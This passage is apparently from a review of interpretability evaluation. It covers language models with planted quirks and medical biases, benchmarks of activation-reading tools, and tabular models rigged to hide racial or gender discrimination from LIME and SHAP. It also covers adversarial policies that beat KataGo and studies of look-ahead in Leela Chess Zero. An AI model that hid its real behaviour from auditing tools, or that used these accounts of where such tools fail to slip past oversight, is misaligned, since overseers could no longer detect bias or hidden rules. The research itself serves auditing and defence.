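The correlations across the Lottery organisms may also have a simpler explanation. The quirks differ in how readable they are and in how much training they took, with the submarine models needing far fewer examples than the cake models, so easier quirks could have left the models less damaged. The retrained Pando models described earlier are better evidence, because Wang and colleagues compared each one with the original model that followed the same rule. However, retraining with DPO also changed other things about the models.

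Another set of model organisms gives less reason to expect a general rule. Wang and colleagues planted medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B, including tendencies to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women and to choose low doses for Asian patients. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the racial bias in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in models with better conversation scores (−0.40).

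Their advice to builders also conflicts with that of Minder and colleagues. Mixing in chat data made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because they picked up the style of the added data, such as its bullet lists. These organisms had almost no readable activation traces to begin with, so mixing had nothing to repair. Wang and colleagues instead recommend DPO followed by merging, which averages the weights of the fine-tuned and original models:

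*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*(original) + *q W*(fine-tuned).

In one model with an age bias, the bias appeared about as often when *q* was reduced from 1 to 0.8, while general ability and naturalness moved back towards those of the original model. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too rare.

So a method's score on planted behaviours sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on its performance elsewhere. The earlier argument about built-in circuits, that failing an easy test rules a method out, holds only if the test is easier in every respect that matters. The logit lens added nothing in Pando, but that may be partly because Pando's models were damaged.

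### Behaviours that nobody planted

One way to avoid these problems is to study habits that a model already has. Karvonen and colleagues, whose *Would this change your answer?* came up above for its negative result, built an automated procedure for doing so:

1. Sample 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users.
2. Have a second language model look for unexpected behaviours that occur in at least 30% of the responses.
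3. Let an agent edit the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways, sampling new responses each time, to find out what drives the behaviour.
4. Have a judge check whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B about code containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma misstated the range, treating `max` as the upper limit. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

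Karvonen and colleagues score tools against the outcomes of the edits rather than against the explanation, which could still be wrong or incomplete. Each test item pairs a behaviour and an edit with the claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are hard to dismiss because they come from edits the agent chose to try.

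The predictor was a language model that read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The three tools were activation oracles, SAE features, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. The table gives the AUROC over 1,294 claims, where guessing would score about 0.5.

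| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE features | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini clearly worse. More tool calls didn't help, nor did an overnight search by another AI model for better prompts and settings. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B.

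The tool outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but not that one caused the other. In three of the 479 cases where the edit mattered, the natural-language autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement of the cause. Vaguer clues were more common, but the predictor could have got most of them from the conversation.

The tool sometimes misled the predictor. Gemma once filled in the name of a Twitch streamer, "xqc", that the user never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about examples of famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

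The same kinds of tool succeed in auditing games partly because a planted quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for the concept that doesn't belong. In natural cases, the cause is usually in the prompt, among many other things the model represents. Most of the tools in Pando had the same trouble separating what a model represents from what it uses.

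The result does not support a general conclusion about interpretability, for two reasons. First, Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching, because a predictor that could intervene on the model would almost be running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Second, nobody knows how well even a predictor that read activations perfectly could do, because some outcomes may be unpredictable without trying the edit.

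People who use these tools often defend them as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had led researchers to the cause of a strange behaviour, and described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This suggests that researchers could have reached the same hypotheses without the autoencoder. The criticism is fair for language models, whose mistakes tend to have causes that another language model can guess. It is weaker for AlphaZero, where researchers hope to find ideas that nobody would have guessed.

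The test itself would transfer well to a chess engine. A researcher could alter a position, for example by removing a pawn, and ask whether AlphaZero would still play the queen move.

### Scoring explanations without an answer key

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, argue that comparing explanations with an ideal answer is a mistake even where one seems available. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly by different mechanisms. An evaluator who fixes one correct explanation for each input rewards that explanation for every model in the set, even a model that relied on something else, such as the hospital's stamp on an X-ray in the earlier example.

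In their numerical example, one model computes 0.7*X*₁ + 0.3*X*₂ and a similar one computes 0.5*X*₁ + 0.3*X*₂, so the first relies relatively more on *X*₁. Common scores measure only whether an explanation puts the features in the right order with the right signs, so any explanation gets the same score for both models.

The first argument is convincing, but it concerns answers about the task rather than the mechanism. The answer key for a compiled network applies only to that network. The second argument shows that these particular scores are too coarse, since comparing the weights would tell the two models apart.

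Their alternative, AXE, asks whether the features in an explanation are enough to predict the model's output. It applies to models that work on tables of data and to explanations that rank the columns by importance:

1. For a given input, take the *n* columns that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the *k* other rows in the data that are most similar on those columns alone.
3. Predict the model's output from its outputs on those rows.
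4. Repeat for every input, and score the explanations by how often the prediction is right.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models rigged to hide discrimination. The models use race or gender to make predictions on real data, but switch to an irrelevant column on the artificial inputs that two popular explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, generate for their calculations. LIME and SHAP therefore report the irrelevant column as the important one. AXE gave its best score to the explanation that identified race or gender in all ten cases. Two older measures, which alter the columns and track how the output changes, failed in 10 of their 20 tests because they also rely on artificial inputs.

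AXE never changes an input, so it can't tell which of two columns a model uses when they vary together. If a postcode column matched race exactly in the data, both columns would pick out the same rows as similar and get the same score, whichever one the model used. Changing the postcode while keeping race the same would separate them, which is an advantage of Karvonen and colleagues' approach.

Edits also can't distinguish two mechanisms that give the same output on every input tested, because an explanation of either one predicts those outputs equally well. This was true of the bracket networks discussed earlier until Li and colleagues tried strings on which counting and nesting disagree. They knew to try those strings because they had both rules in mind. With a superhuman network, a researcher may not know what the rival mechanism is, so she may never think of the input that would reveal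 it. If the two mechanisms agree on every possible input, no prediction can distinguish them, and she has to intervene inside the network.

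## Which right answers are known in chess and Go?

Nobody knows the best move in most chess or Go positions, but in some positions it is certain. The rules settle some questions, and a computer can settle others by working through every possible continuation. Elsewhere, researchers compare a network with a stronger engine or with human concepts, both of which can be wrong. The table lists these standards from most to least certain.

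| Reference | What it can validate | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | What is on the board and which moves are legal | Every position |
| Forced mate | That a move wins | Positions where a search can prove the mate |
| Tablebases and solved games | The result of perfect play and which moves preserve it | Chess with at most seven pieces, small games, some Go endgames |
| Stronger engine or deeper search | Which move is probably best | Every position, with unknown errors |
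| Human concepts | Whether a network represents an idea people already have | Positions that a person or a written rule can label |

### Rules and forced wins

The rules provide exact labels for the board-state metrics used on sparse autoencoders, and for the tests that Lin and colleagues wrote for Leela's features. The rules can also distinguish two similar properties. In Go, a group's liberties are the empty points next to it, and a move is atari if it leaves an opposing group with only one liberty. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of one stone, so that a particular move is atari in one position but not the other. A language model trained on Go labelled the move correctly in both positions in only 14.6% of pairs. In 58.1% it predicted atari both times, perhaps because it was responding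 to any group with few liberties. The same pairs would show whether a probe makes this mistake.

A forced mate is a sequence that ends in checkmate whatever the opponent replies. Once a search has covered every legal defence, the proof holds regardless of how any engine evaluates the position. In *Chess AI* (2021), Leela searched 60 million positions without finding a forced mate, which is a definite error rather than a difference of judgment. Go has a local equivalent in life-and-death problems, which ask whether a group of stones can avoid capture. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 such problems on full-size boards. Programs found exact solutions by concentrating on the area that affects the group. These proofs work when the outcome is near, so they rarely help with a slow regrouping like AlphaZero's queen move.

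### Solved endgames

When few chess pieces remain, a computer can solve every position and store the results in an endgame tablebase. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, describes how programs do this by working backwards from the end of the game. In outline:

1. List every legal position with the given pieces, and mark the checkmates as lost for the player to move.
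2. Mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

*7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post by revoof on the chess site Lichess, announced the first free tablebases for seven pieces, counting the kings. Since a game starts with 32 pieces, tablebases don't cover the opening or the middlegame, and many games end before they apply. Extending them takes a lot of storage. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) reports that an earlier set for seven pieces took up more than a hundred terabytes.

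Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela's moves with tablebases on 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, so a slow win was as good as a fast one. A strong Leela network made 47,586 mistakes without search (0.23%) and 714 with 400 search simulations per move. Mistakes were more frequent in unusual positions. With a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of positions were draws, and the network without search made mistakes in 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of the winning positions.

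Tablebases can also show which part of the engine made an error. In one position, moving the queen to g1 wins and moving it to a1 only draws. The policy gave a1 a slightly higher probability than g1 (10.7% to 9.7%), but the value estimate was 0.35 after g1 and 0.01 after a1, so the search soon chose g1. An explanation of the policy alone would describe a mistake that the full engine doesn't make.

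Haque and colleagues were testing Leela's play, and interpretability researchers seem to have made little use of tablebases. One promising use is to find out what a probe detects. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to identify won endgames. Where Leela's forecast is correct, she can't tell whether the probe detects the true result or only the forecast. She could distinguish the two by testing the probe on positions where the forecast is wrong. If the probe were still right there, the activations would contain information that the forecast didn't use.

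Go has no comparable tablebases, but some endgame puzzles divide the board into small independent areas. A solver can analyse each area separately and combine the results exactly. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which follows AlphaZero's design, on such puzzles. On 22 difficult puzzles, its strong network chose a winning move 58.2% of the time without search and 73.6% with 100 visits (simulated continuations) per move. More search helped at first but then made the results worse. In one puzzle, KataGo chose a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one after a deeper search.

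The solver also distinguishes winning moves from the move that gains most in its own area. In 345 easier positions, KataGo's strong network without search always chose a winning move, but it chose the move with the largest local gain only 72.8% of the time. An explanation that KataGo chooses the move with the largest local gain would therefore pass a test based on winning moves but be wrong in over a quarter of these positions.

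### Solved games

Interpretability researchers have made more use of small games than of tablebases. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Perfect play is known for smaller boards, and some patterns have provable consequences. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero-style agent on a 9×9 board. One of their nine concepts is the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them, so that if the opponent fills one, the player can connect through the other. They tested each concept in two ways:

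- **Probing:** they generated 2,500 boards, with and without the pattern, and trained a probe on each layer. As a control, they trained another probe on boards whose cells they had rearranged in a fixed way, which preserves the information but destroys its meaning in Hex.
- **Behaviour:** they built 100 boards on which the agent wins if it uses the pattern correctly and loses if it doesn't. For patterns that tell a player where not to move, they checked whether the agent avoided those cells.

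By the end of training, the agent could use all the connecting patterns to win. Its play with a pattern generally improved before the probes' accuracy did, which suggests that search discovered the patterns and the network then learned them. Probes were worse at detecting dead cells, which can't affect the outcome whoever fills them, and the agent wasted moves in about 25% of the behavioural tests for these cells. It may still have recognised them, because a wasted move doesn't change the result when the position is already decided. Lovering and colleagues didn't test whether changing the representation of a pattern would change the agent's play.

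*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) uses tic-tac-toe to study language models because a program can label each board exactly by stage of the game, outcome and strategic situation. The researchers trained their sparse autoencoders on general text because features learned from game positions might have reflected the dataset more than the model.

*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) sets a network's weights by hand to play Nim, so both the right move and the mechanism are known. In this version of Nim, players take objects from one of three piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. The winning rule combines the pile sizes in binary by exclusive-or, which gives a 1 wherever an odd number of the sizes have a 1. A player wins by always leaving a combination of 0. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the combination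 is 010. Taking two objects from the first pile leaves 001, 100 and 101, which combine to 000. A check of all 512 positions with up to seven objects per pile confirmed that the network never loses when a win is available. The network would be a good test for circuit discovery, but as with other built-in mechanisms, somebody has to know the rule first.

Solved games also show how far strong play can be from perfect play. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained small AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four and on Chomp, in which players remove blocks from a grid and try not to take a poisoned corner. In 60 Connect Four games, the agents chose an optimal move 78.5% of the time but never played a whole game without a mistake. In 56 randomly generated positions, the figure fell to 58.9%. When the researchers added a solver's answers to the training, the agents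 played 60 perfect games of Chomp on a 10×11 board, yet they chose a winning move in only 29 of 35 random positions on that board. A system can therefore play perfectly in the positions it normally reaches and still be wrong elsewhere. Kong and colleagues did not show that these agents were superhuman, so the results are weak evidence about AlphaZero's error rate.

### Is a superhuman engine a reliable reference?

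An engine can evaluate any position, so researchers often treat its evaluation as the right answer. Chen and colleagues, for example, used KataGo to decide when an atari was worth playing. The best test of this practice is a set of positions where KataGo is badly wrong and people can see why.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such positions by training an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to its weights. It learned to lead KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then to capture the ring. It isn't a good Go player, since amateurs can beat it, but it beat KataGo at every level of search:

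| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, it takes more than an hour to choose a single move on high-end consumer hardware.

For most of the game, KataGo typically predicted with over 99% confidence that it would win, often until one move before it lost the ring. If a researcher used this evaluation as ground truth, she would mark a correct reading of the position as an error. Checking with another engine might not help. The adversary trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from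 the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other players have since used it against several more programs. These programs share AlphaZero's approach to training, so their agreement about a position is weaker evidence than it looks.

Positions like these could be useful for testing interpretability tools, because people know the right answer and the superhuman system gets it wrong. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on a position containing a ring with its activations on the same position after one stone was changed to break the ring. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels (groups of activations with one value per board point) differed strongly at layer 26. Training KataGo to resist the attack altered the same channels. This links the channels to the error, but showing that they cause it would require an intervention.

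KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but further training raised its win rate to 47% at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. For the second defence, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer.

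| Defence | New attack | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More attack positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
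| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when its opponent had 4,096 visits. They also worked well against attacks the program had already seen, but each defended program lost to a new variation that a human could easily handle. The transformer's failure is evidence against blaming the convolutional design. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program plays only opponents that share its weaknesses.

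These positions were engineered, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness earlier, even though KataGo is widely used. KataGo's evaluations are probably good labels for a large sample of ordinary positions. They are much less reliable for a single strange position, the kind people most want explained.

Researchers can catch some errors without knowing the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) compares Leela's evaluations of positions that must have the same value, such as a position and its mirror image. If the evaluations differ, at least one is wrong, but both may be wrong even if they agree. For example, a Go engine that misjudges a ring of stones could easily misjudge its mirror image too.

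### What human concepts can show

When McGrath and colleagues released the preprint of their AlphaZero study in 2021, it was unclear whether a network that had never seen a human game would represent human ideas. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. Many of their concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, which scores features such as king safety and piece mobility. They wrote another 116 themselves, including whether a player has both bishops.

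For each concept, they trained probes on every layer of the network and on many versions saved during training. For concepts with a continuous score, a probe predicts *w·z* + *b* from the activations *z*, with *w* and *b* chosen to minimise

average of (*w·z* + *b* − *c*)² + *λ*(|*w₁*| + |*w₂*| + … + |*b*|).

The penalty, scaled by *λ*, makes the probe rely on few of the layer's 16,384 activations, so that it can't easily compute the concept on its own. They measured success on new positions by *r*², the share of variance in the concept's score that the probe explained. As controls, they trained some probes with the raw board as input and others to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

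Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the board. Accuracy often began to rise about 32,000 steps into the million-step training run. From 64,000 steps, the tenth layer predicted Stockfish's overall score with an *r*² above 0.75. Mate threats by the opponent became steadily easier to predict through the layers, which suggests that the network itself looks at least one move ahead. Accuracy in predicting a general threat score peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply, perhaps because later layers used the information and discarded it. A second training run gave similar results.

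McGrath and colleagues were careful about what this proved. They identified several difficulties:

- There is no value of *r*² at which a concept is definitely present.
- The penalty can hide a concept that the network spreads over many squares.
- Scores such as Stockfish's for threats include a judgment of how serious each threat is, so a low *r*² may mean that AlphaZero doesn't represent threats or that it weighs them differently.
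- A probe may detect something that merely tends to accompany the concept.

Stockfish 8 was also an arbitrary choice of reference. In 12 of the positions where the probe's score differed most from Stockfish's, the probe favoured White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's search continues through exchanges, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for them, whereas AlphaZero's network may have to. The probe's largest apparent errors were therefore partly due to a difference in how the two engines work.

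A concept that nobody can define by a rule needs human labels. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) took these labels from about 10,000 Go games that volunteers had annotated for players seeking advice. They trained probes on two networks to predict whether the comment on a position would contain each of 30 Go terms. One network had learned from human games and played at amateur level, and the other, ELF OpenGo, had learned from self-play. The probes' scores are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

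| Term | Amateur-level network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a corner approach) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Cut (separating two groups) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Average of all keywords | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Average of patterns defined by rules | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Go terms were significantly easier to predict than ordinary control words, and the amateur-level network did better than a random network of the same design. Annotators often mention moves that nobody played and rarely point out an atari that both players can see, so the low scores for some terms don't mean that the networks fail to represent them. Rules gave much higher scores, but it is hard to write one for a vague idea such as influence.

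The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97 across all the words, although one plays like an amateur and the other has beaten top professionals. The probes evidently miss most of what makes ELF OpenGo stronger, since they can detect only ideas that people have already labelled. A high score shows that a superhuman network shares some human knowledge. Finding concepts that people lack requires other methods, because a low score doesn't reveal what the network has learned instead.

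A successful probe also doesn't show that the engine uses the concept. Pando's models represented a car's condition even when their rule didn't depend on it.

To find out whether AlphaZero uses a concept, researchers have to change the concept and see how AlphaZero responds, which is difficult to do on the board. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king. Moving the queen to safety removes the threat of capture but also exposes the king to check, so any change in AlphaZero's evaluation could come from either. Changing AlphaZero's activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network in a state that no real position produces.

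## How can a claim about a chess network's look-ahead be tested?

A chess engine looks ahead by searching through moves that could follow, but its neural network might also look ahead without search, in a single pass through its layers. If it does, its activations should represent future moves, and changing those activations should change the move it rates highest.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests for look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero with the search switched off. The network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and roughly 100 million parameters. It keeps one vector for each of the 64 squares and outputs a probability for every legal move. It is not superhuman without the search. A bot running a slightly smaller version reached a Lichess rating above 2600, far better than most amateurs but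 below the best humans.

Leela calculates a move's probability only from the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela also stores future moves on the squares those moves involve. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. The claim is that Leela represents this third move on h4 before choosing the first, and that its choice depends on this representation. The rival explanation is that Leela has learned many rules of thumb about the current position, such as that checks near an exposed king are often good.

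### Choosing the positions

Many positions need no look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues selected ones that probably do. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line, and used a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters as a filter. They kept a puzzle only if:

- the weak network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%;
- the full network gave each of them at least 50%;
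- the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was usually only one sensible reply.

About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the total.

Activation patching also needs an altered copy of each position. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% but barely changed the weak network's probability for it. From these, they chose the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least overall. An alteration that affects only Leela is more likely to disrupt whatever lets it solve the puzzle, whereas one that affects both networks probably changes something obvious, such as whether a pawn attacks the landing square.

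### Patching one square

The researchers patched one square at one layer at a time and measured the effect as a drop in the log-odds of the winning move, where a move with probability *p* has log-odds

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Suppose patching a square lowers the move's probability from 0.80 to 0.30. Its log-odds fall from ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.386 to ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.847, a drop of 2.23. The same drop would lower a move's probability from 0.50 to 0.10, or from 0.99 to 0.91, so log-odds allow comparisons between puzzles where Leela initially gives the move different probabilities.

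In the early layers, patching mattered most on the altered square itself, since nothing else in the input had changed. In the last layers, it mattered most on the landing square of the first move, from which the network produces its answer. In the layers between, the landing square of the third move became important. At layer 10, patching it lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

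This shows that Leela's preference for the knight sacrifice depends on information stored at h4, but not that the information represents its rook moving there later. For example, if the altered piece guards h4, the preference could instead come from a rule of thumb about unguarded squares near the king.

### Following the information through the network

Each attention head has a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that determine how much information each square receives from every other. When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's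 other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

Another experiment addresses the rival explanation more directly. The researchers found 22 heads whose weights resemble the legal moves of a knight, 27 for a bishop and 29 for a rook. In the example, they would stop information from leaving h4 through the rook heads, except to the square where the rook currently stands. Leela could still represent the rook's move to h4 but would have trouble computing what the rook would attack from there. On puzzles whose best line continued past the third move, this kind of intervention lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking heads for the wrong kind of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This is the study's best evidence for look-ahead, because a rule about the current position would have no obvious reason to depend on what a rook could do from a square it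 has not reached.

Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. It gives each square *y* the score

(*U h_y*) · (*V h_t*),

where *h_y* is the square's activation vector, *h_t* is the vector at the first move's landing square, and *U* and *V* are learned matrices. The form imitates the way an attention head matches squares. After layer 12, the highest-scoring square was correct in 92% of test puzzles, compared with 15% for probes trained on a network with random weights. The control shows that the probe doesn't solve the puzzles by itself. However, a trained network might represent threats and weak squares from which a probe could work out the third move, even if the network never did so. The probe result therefore depends on the interventions for its interpretation.

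The findings also vary with the type of puzzle. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. Most effects were much weaker in the remaining 17%, and the result for L12H12 reversed, with the other 4,095 weights mattering more than the one thought to carry the look-ahead.

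### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to later moves. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected Leela's choice of first move in most types of puzzle. Patching the landing square of the seventh move had a small effect, and a probe on Leela could predict that move only slightly better than a probe on a random network.

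The effects depended on which moves landed on the same square. The fifth move mattered a lot when the opponent had recaptured on both previous turns, but hardly at all when it captured on the square the opponent had just moved to. The attention head L12H12 seemed to follow the same patterns at different distances into the future, which Cruz takes as evidence of a general mechanism, although a few types of puzzle did not fit. L12H12 also mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in the rest.

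Probes could find the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching the squares those moves landed on had no clear effect unless one of the player's own moves landed on the same square. Leela may not use this information, or it may use it through many small contributions that patching one square can't reveal. Jenner and colleagues suggest another possibility, that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

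A real search would also compare different lines. Cruz tested for this with puzzles in which Leela favored two first moves about equally, each with its own predictable continuation. Only about 600 of 4 million Lichess puzzles met these conditions. Patching the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, which Cruz interprets as the network considering both. But probabilities add up to one, so anything that lowers the probability of one of two leading moves tends to raise that of the other. The result therefore supports the claim that each first move depends on its own follow-up, but is weak evidence that Leela compares the lines.

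Cruz acknowledges that none of this settles whether the network plans ahead or uses sophisticated pattern matching. A pattern that covers a sacrifice, a recapture and a rook's path to h4 would involve many of the same squares. The distinction would matter most in unfamiliar positions, where a general procedure should keep working and a stored pattern might not.

### Finding the answer and playing something else

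Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves. When Leela failed a puzzle, they had no reason to expect its activations to represent the best line, and they couldn't easily test for another line without knowing what it was. They therefore didn't examine what happens when look-ahead finds the right move but the network still rates another move higher.

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to find such cases. Using nearly the same filters, they selected puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They call these forgotten puzzles and found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the same network solved.

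Some of these forgotten puzzles could be flukes, since a poor guess at one layer might happen to be the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on them. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could find the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. They counted look-ahead as present if patching that square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. By this standard, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test.

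In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final multilayer perceptron must have displaced it. The winning line usually involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually ranked a quiet move first instead. In 97% of cases, the network's value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it ranked first, so its choice was a mistake by its own standards. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, an average of 93.1% of visits went to the winning move.

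Their explanation is that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. To test it, they took a score for the opponent's threats from Stockfish 8 and measured how much Leela's preferences tend to change that score:

Δ*c* = Σ *π*(*m*) [*c*(position after *m*) − *c*(current position)],

where *π*(*m*) is the probability of move *m*. They then found the direction in the activations that most affects Δ*c* and steered the network to care less about those threats. This is the intervention that recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, it solved 519 more and lost 129. Random vectors of the same length did much worse.

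The steering result supports the safety explanation, but probably makes it look stronger than it is. With the same intervention, Leela also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which the winning move had never ranked first at any layer. The logit lens had detected no suppressed solution to recover in those puzzles. Steering may have made Leela more aggressive, which helps in puzzles full of sacrifices. That could also explain why Leela solved some of the recovered puzzles.

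These findings replicate the evidence for look-ahead and extend it to puzzles that the first study excluded, but they also limit what the original claim can predict. Someone who found the rook move represented at h4 might reasonably expect Leela to play the knight sacrifice, but in a forgotten puzzle that expectation would be wrong. Look-ahead influences which move the network prefers but does not always decide it. The network's mistake may not matter for the complete engine, which usually finds the winning move with enough search.

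### Reading individual features

The look-ahead studies trace how information moves between squares but don't describe most of what it contains. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues tried to describe it by breaking a newer and larger Leela network, BT4, into sparse features. They replaced each multilayer perceptron with a transcoder and each attention layer with a counterpart called Lorsa, whose features also show which squares they draw information from. Each replacement has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square.

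In the knight sacrifice described earlier, BT4 has active features for a rook attack at h4, and a late attention feature carries this information back to g6. This route is similar to the one found in another network with a different method, though it was shown in only one position. Lin and colleagues also compared BT4's top two moves in many positions and found that the 100 most influential features for each move overlapped by only 7% on average. This suggests that the network evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel.

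Two results from the chess rules they wrote to check their readings appeared earlier, and the table adds six more.

| Reading of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Squares the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Landing square of the preferred move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook gives checkmate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
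| Squares of the same colour as the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |
| Starting square of the preferred move | 88.0% | 1.7% |

High precision isn't enough to establish what a feature represents, though Lin and colleagues argue that it supports their readings even when recall is low. They read one feature as marking squares of the king's colour. Half the board satisfies this rule, but the feature is inactive on more than 90% of those squares, so something else must determine when it fires. A feature for squares attacked by a bishop on that colour would also have perfect precision under this rule, because such a bishop can never attack a square of the other colour. In the example the researchers show, the actual feature fires on every square of the king's colour at once, so the condition missing from the rule probably concerns the whole position.

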